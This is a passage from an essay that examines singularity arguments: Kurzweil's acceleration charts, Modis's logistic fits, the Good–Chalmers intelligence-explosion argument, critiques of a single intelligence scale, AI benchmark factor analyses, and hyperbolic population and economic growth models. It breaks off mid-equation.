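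The line on Kurzweil's chart arises because each event on a list has to fall between the previous one and the present. The gap after an event from 1,000 years ago can be at most 1,000 years, and the gap after one from 30 years ago can be at most 30. Any list with events at all these scales must therefore slope downward when plotted, and the slope is straight if the list has about the same number of events for each factor of ten. Kurzweil's chart fits this pattern. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and the gap before the next event is about half that. The personal computer was about thirty years old when the book came out, and the gap after it is also about half its age.

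The chart could have come out differently, since a list with one event every half billion years would give a flat line. It slopes because the compilers judged that agriculture, printing and the personal computer belong on the same list as the first cells. They may be right, but the chart has no measure of importance that could confirm it.

The straight line also doesn't match the law. Gaps that shrink in proportion to the time left before the present describe hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at whatever date the person drawing the chart calls the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, a re-analysis in the Journal of Big History, accordingly discusses the milestones as a case of a mathematical singularity. If the rate instead doubled every decade, a paradigm shift that took five years in 2000 would have taken more than five billion years in 1700,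 longer than the Earth has existed. Kurzweil avoids this by saying that the acceleration has itself accelerated, so the doubling time used to be longer. But then the ten-year doubling time applies to recent decades at most, and the four billion years of milestones aren't evidence for it.

The writer Kevin Kelly made part of this case in 2006, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He reported that the journalist Kevin Drum had extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped about thirty years short of the present, and that the extended line seemed to put the singularity in the present. Kelly argued that someone drawing the same chart in 1800 would also have found a singularity in his own time. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He explained that one can extend a straight line into the future only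 when the time axis is linear, and that the charts were meant only to show that paradigm shifts had accelerated. He is right about the mathematics, but this means that "Countdown to Singularity" can't be used to predict when the singularity will happen.

### Modis and the S-curve

Modis drew the opposite conclusion from much the same data. He had grouped the listed events into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and Kurzweil reproduced them in the book as further evidence of smooth acceleration. Modis instead fitted a logistic curve to them and, according to Singularity Weblog, found that it had peaked around 1990. The milestones aren't enough to show which fit is right, because hardly any of them fall after that date.

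Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argued that natural growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left, as with rabbits in a fenced field. Kurzweil replies to such arguments that a new S-curve replaces each old one. Modis answered that the sequence can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but both sequences ended. In Modis's model, the individual waves become shorter as the larger curve nears its ceiling. Products that replace one another ever more quickly could therefore be a sign that a technology is nearing its limit, whereas Kurzweil would see acceleration.

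Modis also forecast that if change followed the exponential he had fitted, 2025 alone would bring more milestones than the whole twentieth century. On his logistic curve, change was about to slow, and the baby boomers would see more of it than anyone before or after them. The year 2025 has passed, and it is hard to name several events in it on the scale of the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure. This counts against the exponential that Modis fitted, but Kurzweil's doubling implies slower progress. It implies that 2025 contained about two-fifths as much progress as the twentieth century, and that no single year will match that century until almost 2040. Two-fifths of a century's progress is still a great deal for one year, but without a measure of progress, nobody can show that it didn't happen.

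His forecasts of things people can count did worse. He expected internet use to stop at 72 percent of the American population and to rise to only 33 percent outside the United States and the European Union. By 2024, more than nine in ten Americans and about two-thirds of the world's population were online. In 2012, he argued that the number of transistors on a microprocessor would grow less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. He was looking at Intel's processors, but the number on Nvidia's largest graphics chips rose from about 7 billion in 2012 to about 80 billion in 2022. The method has also had successes. From data up to 1988, Modis predicted that AIDS would account for no more than about 2.3 percent of American deaths, when others feared much worse, and the figures up to the late 1990s matched his forecast.

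Modis's treatment of world population shows why the results vary so much. A logistic curve fitted to the years since 1900 levels off at around ten billion people. When Modis fitted one to the past two thousand years, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 percent either way. Changing where the data begin thus changes the ceiling by a factor of more than a hundred. Modis is probably right that every growth process levels off somewhere. Kurzweil agrees, but expects it to happen long after the singularity. The early part of a curve isn't enough to settle their disagreement about how high the ceiling is.

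In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis complained that Kurzweil neglects precise definitions, checks on the data and estimates of uncertainty. Modis's own record suggests that he should have allowed for more uncertainty too, but the complaint is fair. If the rate of progress doubled every fifteen years instead of every ten, the twenty-first century would bring about 2,200 years of progress, not 14,800.

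### Why it always looks near

Kelly had a simpler objection, which applies to any exponential curve, however good the data. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive, but an exponential has no knee. If something doubles every decade, the last decade on an ordinary chart always accounts for half of the total height. On a chart that ends in 2000, the line shoots up in the 1990s. On one that ends in 2050, the line looks flat until 2000, when it has reached only 3 percent of its final height, and shoots up in the 2040s. Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom that appears whenever people look back along an exponential, and so is always near.

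Exponential growth is also quite ordinary. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* gives the example of a bank account that earns interest, which grows exponentially without being special.

The American historian Henry Adams anticipated Kurzweil by a century. Fisher and Severini describe how he worked out a "law of acceleration" in 1904 from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. His prediction is only partly an example of Kelly's illusion, because his latest date was more than a century away. It better illustrates how little anyone can infer about the rest of history from a steady doubling in one commodity.

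In his response to Kelly, Kurzweil granted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but said that its consequences vary along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. A decade later, a rise from 10 million to 80 million looked identical on a logarithmic chart but changed life for much of the world. He added that the singularity is not a discrete event, and that he was thinking of a black hole's event horizon, which is difficult to see past, rather than a point of infinite growth. This moves him from accelerating change toward a prediction horizon, though a mild one, since he thinks people can still say meaningful things about what lies beyond it.

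The Arpanet example is a good answer to Kelly. The later growth was important relative to the number of people in the world, a fixed quantity that has nothing to do with the shape of the curve. A curve with no special points can still cross a threshold that matters for some other reason. Kurzweil's forecasts for computing rely on thresholds of this kind, so Kelly's objection doesn't apply to their dates. In 2001, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the processing capacity of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains together around 2049.

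Kurzweil's predictions depend on whether the trends he plots are evidence of progress toward human-level intelligence. He acknowledges that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient for it. He expected the software to come mainly from studying the brain, and in 2005 he predicted that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how all its regions work. They still don't, although AI has advanced a long way by other means.

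## The intelligence explosion and whether intelligence has a single scale

Kurzweil's forecasts depend on trends that go back decades or more, while Good's argument for an intelligence explosion depends only on there being a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.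 He expected this machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how later ones would work because ultraintelligent machines would design them.

The argument is only a few lines long and leaves out a step. A machine can be a better designer than any human and still be unable to design anything better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step. People design the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. If it can design a machine better than any that people can design, it can design one better than itself.

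Good's definition guarantees only this first round, because it compares the machine with people and not with other machines. The process continues only if each more intelligent machine is also a better designer than the one before. Most philosophical work on the argument since 1965 has concerned that assumption, or the idea of "more intelligent" it relies on.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers calls a machine "AI" if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" if it is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

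1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he claims much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. He also qualifies every line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. He thinks the most likely defeater is that people or machines won't want to continue.

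His main reason for expecting human-level AI is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so it doesn't matter whether the simulation is conscious. He also argues that if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it faster. He later gave this argument a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, even if it almost never does. Our existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

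Getting from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because people don't have more intelligent children by getting better at it. Brain simulation has a similar problem, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Programming and machine learning look more promising, since people have been able to improve almost every program they have written. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Machine learning, which is extendible in his sense, has since brought AI closer to that level than any other method.

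### The proportionality thesis

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's explosion. Chalmers supposes that each machine creates a successor that is more intelligent by at least some fixed amount or ratio. This would follow from what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

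Suppose human intelligence is 1 and each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. The 49th generation is then more than a hundred times as intelligent as a human. If instead the first gain is 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, every machine still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. An endless series of improvements is therefore not enough for an explosion. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that such a shrinking series would reach a limit. Chalmers answered, correctly, that his premises rule it out by requiring each step to be at least as large as the first, but that requirement still has to be defended.

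In its defence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, because Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The example shows that a little more ability can produce a far more useful machine. However, the early computers were much less intelligent than Turing, so they provide no evidence on whether a cleverer designer produces a proportionately cleverer designer.

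A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences suggested a parody that shows the same gap. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers's explanation is that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that human brains limit how much anyone can learn. Machine designers differ from teachers in that they can redesign the learner as well as the lessons. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone doesn't make an explosion unquestionable.

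Chalmers thought that the success of his argument might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 replies to his paper concentrated on it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) has since argued against the growth that the thesis implies. More basically, a 10 percent gain in intelligence makes sense only if intelligence can be measured on a scale where percentages are meaningful. Chalmers admits that almost any measure on which his argument works can be rescaled so that the argument fails. He therefore limits the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but some critics deny that any such measures exist.

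### The case against a single ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly (2017) asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a dolphin, a parrot, an octopus and a squirrel. Nobody has evidence for any such order. Squirrels are dim in most ways, but they can remember for years where they buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly compares ranking minds this way to the old picture of evolution as a ladder with humans at the top. Biologists now draw evolution as a disk that spreads outward from the first organisms, with all living species on the rim, because humans and cockroaches have been evolving for equally long. He thinks minds have spread out in the same way, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

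In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) writes that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional and the set of intelligent agents as well-ordered in the mathematical sense, though neither discusses intelligence at any length. They need only a total order, in which any two agents can be ranked. A well-order also requires every group of agents, however large, to have a least intelligent member. The positive fractions, for example, are totally ordered but not well-ordered, because there is no smallest one.

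The objection returned in July 2026, after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter (2026) argued in reply, in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, that asking whether humans or machines are more intelligent makes no sense. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that this unevenness can occur within a single field, where a system may combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make.

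If intelligence consists of many separate abilities, as these critics argue, an overall score has to give each of them a weight, and different weights produce different rankings. Unless something about the world makes one set of weights correct, there is no fact about which of two minds is more intelligent. Each of Chalmers's premises relies on that comparison, so without such a fact his argument would have no definite meaning, rather than being false. Chalmers accepts that AI+ and AI++ don't "even make sense" if there is no such thing as intelligence or if nobody can compare it between systems.

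### Better in every respect

An example with two tests is enough to show the extent to which the objection holds. The table gives the scores of three imaginary systems and two ways of averaging them.

| System | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 76 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C | 95 | 65 | 80 | 89 |

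B beats A if the tests count equally, but A beats B if the first test counts for more than four-sevenths of the total. The scores don't determine which weights to use, so the critics are right about these two systems. But C beats both under any positive weights, because it has the highest score on each test. Mathematicians call this a partial order, which ranks some pairs, such as A and C, but not others, such as A and B.

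*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly from Princeton's CITP, argues that "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. It gives the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than the essay's author because they are better at all of these skills.

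Good defines his machine as one that surpasses people in all intellectual activities, so we can call it superior without deciding how much each activity counts. Thorstad says that Good's claim is most naturally understood by assuming an unambiguous concept of general intelligence. That may be true of Good's conclusion that intelligence would explode, but his definition doesn't need such a concept. Even Kelly ranks some minds above others. His list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind and one that can create a greater mind that creates a yet greater one, which is Good's explosion.

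Kelly also makes a more modest claim, that no single machine will ever do everything better than we do. He argues that engineers can't optimise every dimension at once, and that a tool that does many jobs does none of them as well as specialised tools. That prediction could turn out to be false, so he can't also hold that the comparison is meaningless. The trade-offs he describes are real for a given budget. With a larger budget or a better method, designers can often improve everything together. A new laptop, for example, is faster and lighter than one from 1995 and has more storage. A general machine could also lose to a specialised chess program and still beat every human at chess.

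The partial order also has limits. C comes out ahead on both tests, which isn't surprising when there are only two. If two minds were scored at random on ten unrelated abilities, the chance that a particular one would win on all ten would be 1 in 1,024. "Better in every respect" also depends on which respects are on the list. If we add a test of finding buried acorns and B does better on it, C no longer beats B under all weights. Good's list contains only human intellectual activities, which is reasonable for a comparison with people, but nobody has written it out. A reader of the Princeton essay similarly complained that we know what skills a centre fielder needs but may not understand intelligence as well.

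A partial order also doesn't measure distances. It ranks C above B without showing whether C is slightly or enormously better, but Good's machine is supposed to far surpass us.

### Two attempts at a general measure

Psychologists have long argued that human abilities come close to a single scale. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as vocabulary and mental rotation of shapes. A statistical factor that summarises these correlations, called *g*, accounts for roughly 40 to 50 percent of the variation in people's scores on a typical set of tests. When abilities are correlated, the choice of weights has much less effect on overall rankings, and one person beats another on every test far more often than if the abilities were unrelated.

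But *g* need not be a single thing in the brain. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests will correlate even if the mind consists of many independent abilities, provided each test draws on a large number of them and the selections overlap. Chalmers cites a more recent critic, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who argues that *g* is a product of the statistics. And correlations among humans don't carry over to other minds. A person who can multiply ten-digit numbers in her head is probably good at other things too, but a pocket calculator can do only arithmetic.

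Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure for any agent at all in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and give it a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which may be anything from a simple guessing game to a simulated world. V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the environment, so simple environments have a small K. The sum covers every environment that a computer could produce. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

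This measure gives every agent a single number, so all agents can be ranked on one scale. It does so by fixing the weights, which are based on the old preference for simple hypotheses rather than on how useful or important an ability is. The number cannot be computed exactly, because no program can find K in every case. K also depends on the programming language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved that the choice of language is not a minor detail for this measure, and described the resulting ranking as entirely subjective.

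They also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any way of behaving, there is an environment that rewards exactly that behaviour. This is the acorn problem in its most general form. Superiority in every respect is therefore impossible, and a claim like Good's makes sense only for a limited list of tasks.

The measure also has a maximum score of 1, which is awkward for believers in an intelligence explosion. If a human scored 0.02, no agent could be more than fifty times as intelligent, so the hundredfold gain in the earlier example would be impossible. This ceiling comes more from the formula than from any limit on minds, because a different scale could remove it without changing how agents rank.

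### An explosion without general intelligence

Chalmers has a better reply, which doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. His argument uses only two particular capacities, which he calls G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that we can create systems with more G than we have, and any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity we care about, and enough G will raise it past any given level. If these conditions hold and nothing interferes, G and H will both explode.

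G might be programming ability and H a particular kind of scientific reasoning. Suppose a hundredfold rise in reasoning requires a thousandfold rise in programming ability. If programming ability grows 10 percent per generation, this takes 73 generations, compared with 49 for a hundredfold rise in programming ability alone. The link between the two can therefore be quite weak and still be enough. A link can also be indirect. Better programmers may be no happier than others, but they may be better able to create happy systems. The links need to hold only within some type of system that can continue the series, not among all possible minds.

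This version doesn't require ranking the intelligence of a dolphin against that of a parrot, or A's against B's. An intelligence explosion could therefore be a coherent idea even if intelligence has no single scale.

The loop doesn't need one system that is good at everything. If A takes the first test in the table and B the second, together they score 90 and 60. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues that the direct path to an intelligence explosion doesn't rely on agents with general intelligence. Kelly concedes that machines as a class can beat any human at running, lifting and cutting, though he says no single machine can beat an average human at everything physical. If the same became true of the tasks involved in designing AI, a collection of specialized systems could run Good's loop, with each system improving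 the others.

Part of the objection remains an empirical question. Chalmers describes a correlation obstacle, in which programming ability might explode while the ability to solve social problems, wage war or make peace hardly changes. He suspects that enough abilities are linked to make an explosion interesting, but says the extent of the links is an open question. Kelly's uneven minds are a reason to doubt that all the important abilities would rise together.

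Chalmers defines proportionate increases by ratios, so G must have a scale on which ratios make sense. If all we know is that each system is a better programmer than the last, we can label the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, in which case G explodes, or 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on, in which case it levels off. The ranking is the same either way, so "at least proportionate" has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a unit. Suitable units may exist for narrow abilities. For programming, one might be the number of hours a skilled programmer would need for the longest job that a system can finish. Intelligence in general has no such unit, which is an advantage of talking about programming instead.

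The objection is therefore strongest against claims such as Kurzweil's that people merged with machines will become a billion times more intelligent by 2045. Thorstad grants the concept of general intelligence for the sake of argument, but still asks what it means to say that the intelligence of artificial agents has grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years. Kelly asked many AI experts for evidence that AI was doubling in intelligence at regular intervals, and they agreed that they had no measure that could show it. Kurzweil himself replied that AI advances by levels, and that each additional level requires exponentially more computation and complexity. Exponential growth in computation would then raise AI's intelligence in equal steps, which is very different from a billionfold increase.

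### What the test scores of AI systems show

Whether abilities rise together can be studied in existing AI systems, which developers test on many benchmarks, or standard sets of problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in the field, combines the results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The index gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which says how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

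1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 percent. With a slope of 0.1, a model whose capability is ten points above the benchmark's difficulty would score 73 percent, and one twenty points above would score 88 percent. The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. This is useful because new models soon get nearly full marks on old benchmarks.

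The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch fixes them by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. This makes GPT-5's score 15 percent higher. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, it would be 67 percent higher, and every prediction would be the same. Percentage differences between scores are therefore meaningless, although absolute differences are meaningful if the curve has the right shape. This means the best-known measure of AI's general capability can't be used to determine whether a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to another one.

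The index also can't show that capability has one dimension, because it is built on that assumption. It would rank A and B from the table just as it would any other pair. To test the assumption, researchers use principal-component analysis. They treat each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark, and look for the direction in which the points spread out most. If ten benchmarks all correlate with one another at 0.4, that direction explains 46 percent of the variation, much as in human intelligence tests. If they all correlate at 0.8, it explains 82 percent.

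In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for common components in the scores of dozens of language models on standard benchmarks. One component explained nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three together explained about 97 percent. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, while the other two mostly reflected mathematics and programming. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac likewise found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests.

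The choice of models helps to explain these high figures. In a school with pupils aged six to sixteen, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because older pupils do better at both. Among the ten-year-olds alone, the correlation is much weaker. Samples of AI models usually include both small and large models, or old and new ones, so much of the common factor may just reflect how much computing power and data went into each.

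*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham's analysis of Epoch's own benchmark data, supports this caution. Burnham again found a dominant component for overall capability. The second component separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they were relatively good at long tasks with software tools and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Developers with similar budgets had evidently improved different abilities, which is the kind of trade-off Kelly had in mind.

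Comparisons of models with people are more uneven than comparisons among models. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Dawn Song and colleagues, scores AI on ten human abilities drawn from research on intelligence tests. Each ability gets up to ten points, with full marks for the level of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
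| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The totals depend on giving all ten abilities the same weight, which is an arbitrary choice. But no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did better on seven abilities and equally well on the other three, so "more capable" has a clear meaning when comparing these two models. GPT-5 and a well-educated adult are harder to rank. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, but the scores are capped at the adult's level, so they don't show how far ahead it was in areas such as breadth of knowledge.

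AI has advanced since then, but Bostrom still saw that weakness in 2026. According to The Week, he compared using current AIs to working with a brilliant, very well-educated recruit who is always on the first day of the job. Drexler had argued earlier that definitions of superintelligence confuse competence with the ability to learn. In people, the two usually go together, because we have to learn nearly everything we can do. A language model acquires most of its competence in training and may then learn very little from its work.

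This makes it risky to assume that today's common factor will persist. Language models resemble one another partly because companies train them in similar ways on much of the same text. The best AI systems of 2016 included a Go program that could beat a world champion and programs that could translate, but neither kind could do the other's task. The common factor appeared when developers started training general language models, and another change of method could weaken it. Developers can already train models most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of programming. If models' abilities at these tasks pulled far ahead of their other abilities, Chalmers's G could explode without producing a machine that surpassed people in all the activities on Good's list.

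## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

Good and Chalmers described their feedback loop in words. Other researchers have written similar loops as equations, and some of these give a date on which a quantity becomes infinite. The best-known one models human population rather than machines, and gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

### The doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Their formula was

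N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. It typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026.

The formula rests on a suggestion by von Foerster and his colleagues that, because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger human population would be better at overcoming nature and would grow at a higher percentage rate. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, by contrast, compete for food, so their growth slows as their numbers rise, and they follow an S-curve. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population N, growth is hyperbolic. The formula's exponent is 0.99, so its curve is almost exactly the simplest hyperbola.

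The date was partly a joke. According to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020), the formula was tongue-in-cheek and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The estimate had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the data couldn't determine a particular day. The paper also predicted that our great-great-grandchildren would be squeezed to death rather than starve. With the paper's figure for the Earth's land area, the formula leaves one square foot of land per person about an hour before the population becomes infinite.

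The table compares the formula with the actual population. The 1960 figure comes from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, the 2000 and 2020 figures from Worldometer's *World Population*, and the 2026 figure from a United Nations projection in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has a slightly lower figure for 2026, 8.2 billion.

| Middle of the year | Formula | Actual population |
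| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The formula fit population growth well for more than thirty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway between the original paper and its predicted doomsday. By 2020 the formula's figure was more than three times the actual population, and by the middle of 2026 it was nearly sixty times the actual population.

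The growth rate had diverged from the curve much earlier. The formula requires a rate of 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 3.8 percent in 2000 and 15.5 percent in 2020. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that the actual rate peaked at just over 2 percent in 1963 and was below 1 percent by 2020. In the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula required, and the resulting lead over the curve took about three decades to disappear.

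The formula also fails in the distant past. As von Foerster and colleagues pointed out, it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### Why population followed the curve

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) later gave a better explanation for the curve than cooperation in general, by combining two older ideas. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until the available technology can support no more people, so better technology produces more people rather than richer ones. The second is that more people make more inventions. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so if everyone has an equal chance of inventing something, technology improves at a rate proportional to population.

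Together these ideas form a loop in which twice as many people improve technology at twice the rate, which makes population grow at twice the percentage rate. The growth rate of population is gp/(1 − α), where p is population, g is each person's inventiveness, and α measures how far extra workers raise output from a fixed amount of land. This equation produces the same hyperbola as before, but through a mechanism that researchers can test.

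Kremer tested it on estimates that start a million years ago, when about 125,000 early humans were alive. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 percent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth, and population alone explained 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62 percent when Kremer gave more weight to the longer periods, whose averages are less noisy.

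The early population estimates are also rough. Kremer's table has 170 million people in the year 1, while the doomsday formula gives 95 million, so the close fit reported in 1960 depended partly on which estimates it used. And many things besides population have accelerated over a million years. Kremer's stronger evidence therefore comes from comparing parts of the world that had no contact before about 1500. Those with more land, and so more people to begin with, had faster technological change, as his model predicts.

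The model can also explain why the curve failed. When technology improves faster than population can grow, incomes rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, so better technology stops producing more people. Kremer noted in a footnote that without this change, known as the demographic transition, his equation would give an infinite population in finite time.

### A date for the world economy

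Even if extra wealth no longer leads to population growth, it can still pay for more invention. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) therefore studies gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The series starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion. A curve of von Foerster's type fits the series very well. The curve passes $500 trillion in 2037 and becomes infinite in 2047.

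Roodman had hoped that adding random shocks, such as plagues and wars, would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but they didn't. In his random model, a world that starts from the output of 10,000 BCE becomes infinitely rich in 1527 in the median case. Starting from 2019, the median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance of never reaching infinity is 1 in 10^69. Roodman notes that these figures leave out uncertainty about whether the equation has the right form, which a sceptic would doubt first.

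He also tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and predicting the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulated histories, so the Industrial Revolution was a bigger break than the model allows. All four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model implies an even chance that the world economy will be growing by 30 percent a year by 2043, compared with about 3 percent recently.

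Other growth models also reach infinity. In economist Robert Solow's standard model, technology improves at a steady rate that nothing in the economy affects, so growth is steady too. Roodman found that if people in the model can invest in technology just as they invest in machinery, the economy becomes unstable and its output usually reaches infinity in a finite time. Solow objected to models in which output exceeds any stated bound "before Christmas".

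Roodman illustrates the explosion with an economy that has one unit each of labour, machinery, education and technology, and an output of 1. Over a generation, each input grows by an amount equal to output, so all four double. Doubling the labour, machinery and education doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. In the next generation each input rises from 2 to 6, and output rises to 36. Over the following three generations, each input grows to 42, then 1,806, then more than 3 million. These numbers are all finite, but if the economy reinvests continuously instead of once a generation, the inputs become infinite at the end of the first generation.

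Roodman concluded that the infinity comes from treating innovation as instantaneous. Real inventions take time to spread, and any delay keeps output finite, although it can still become extremely large. He also added natural resources that the economy uses up. In that simulation, output exploded and then collapsed, which shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting endless growth.

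One commenter on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* saw no paradox to explain, because models of early growth naturally stop working at some point. That fairly describes what happened to population. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) gives a more specific account of the economy. Output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, even though world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000. Davidson thinks the demographic transition explains both facts, because rising output used to lead to more people, who had more ideas, but it no longer does. If machines could do research, rising output could again lead to more researchers. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

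### What makes a curve reach infinity

Researchers who model AI that helps to build better AI often use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

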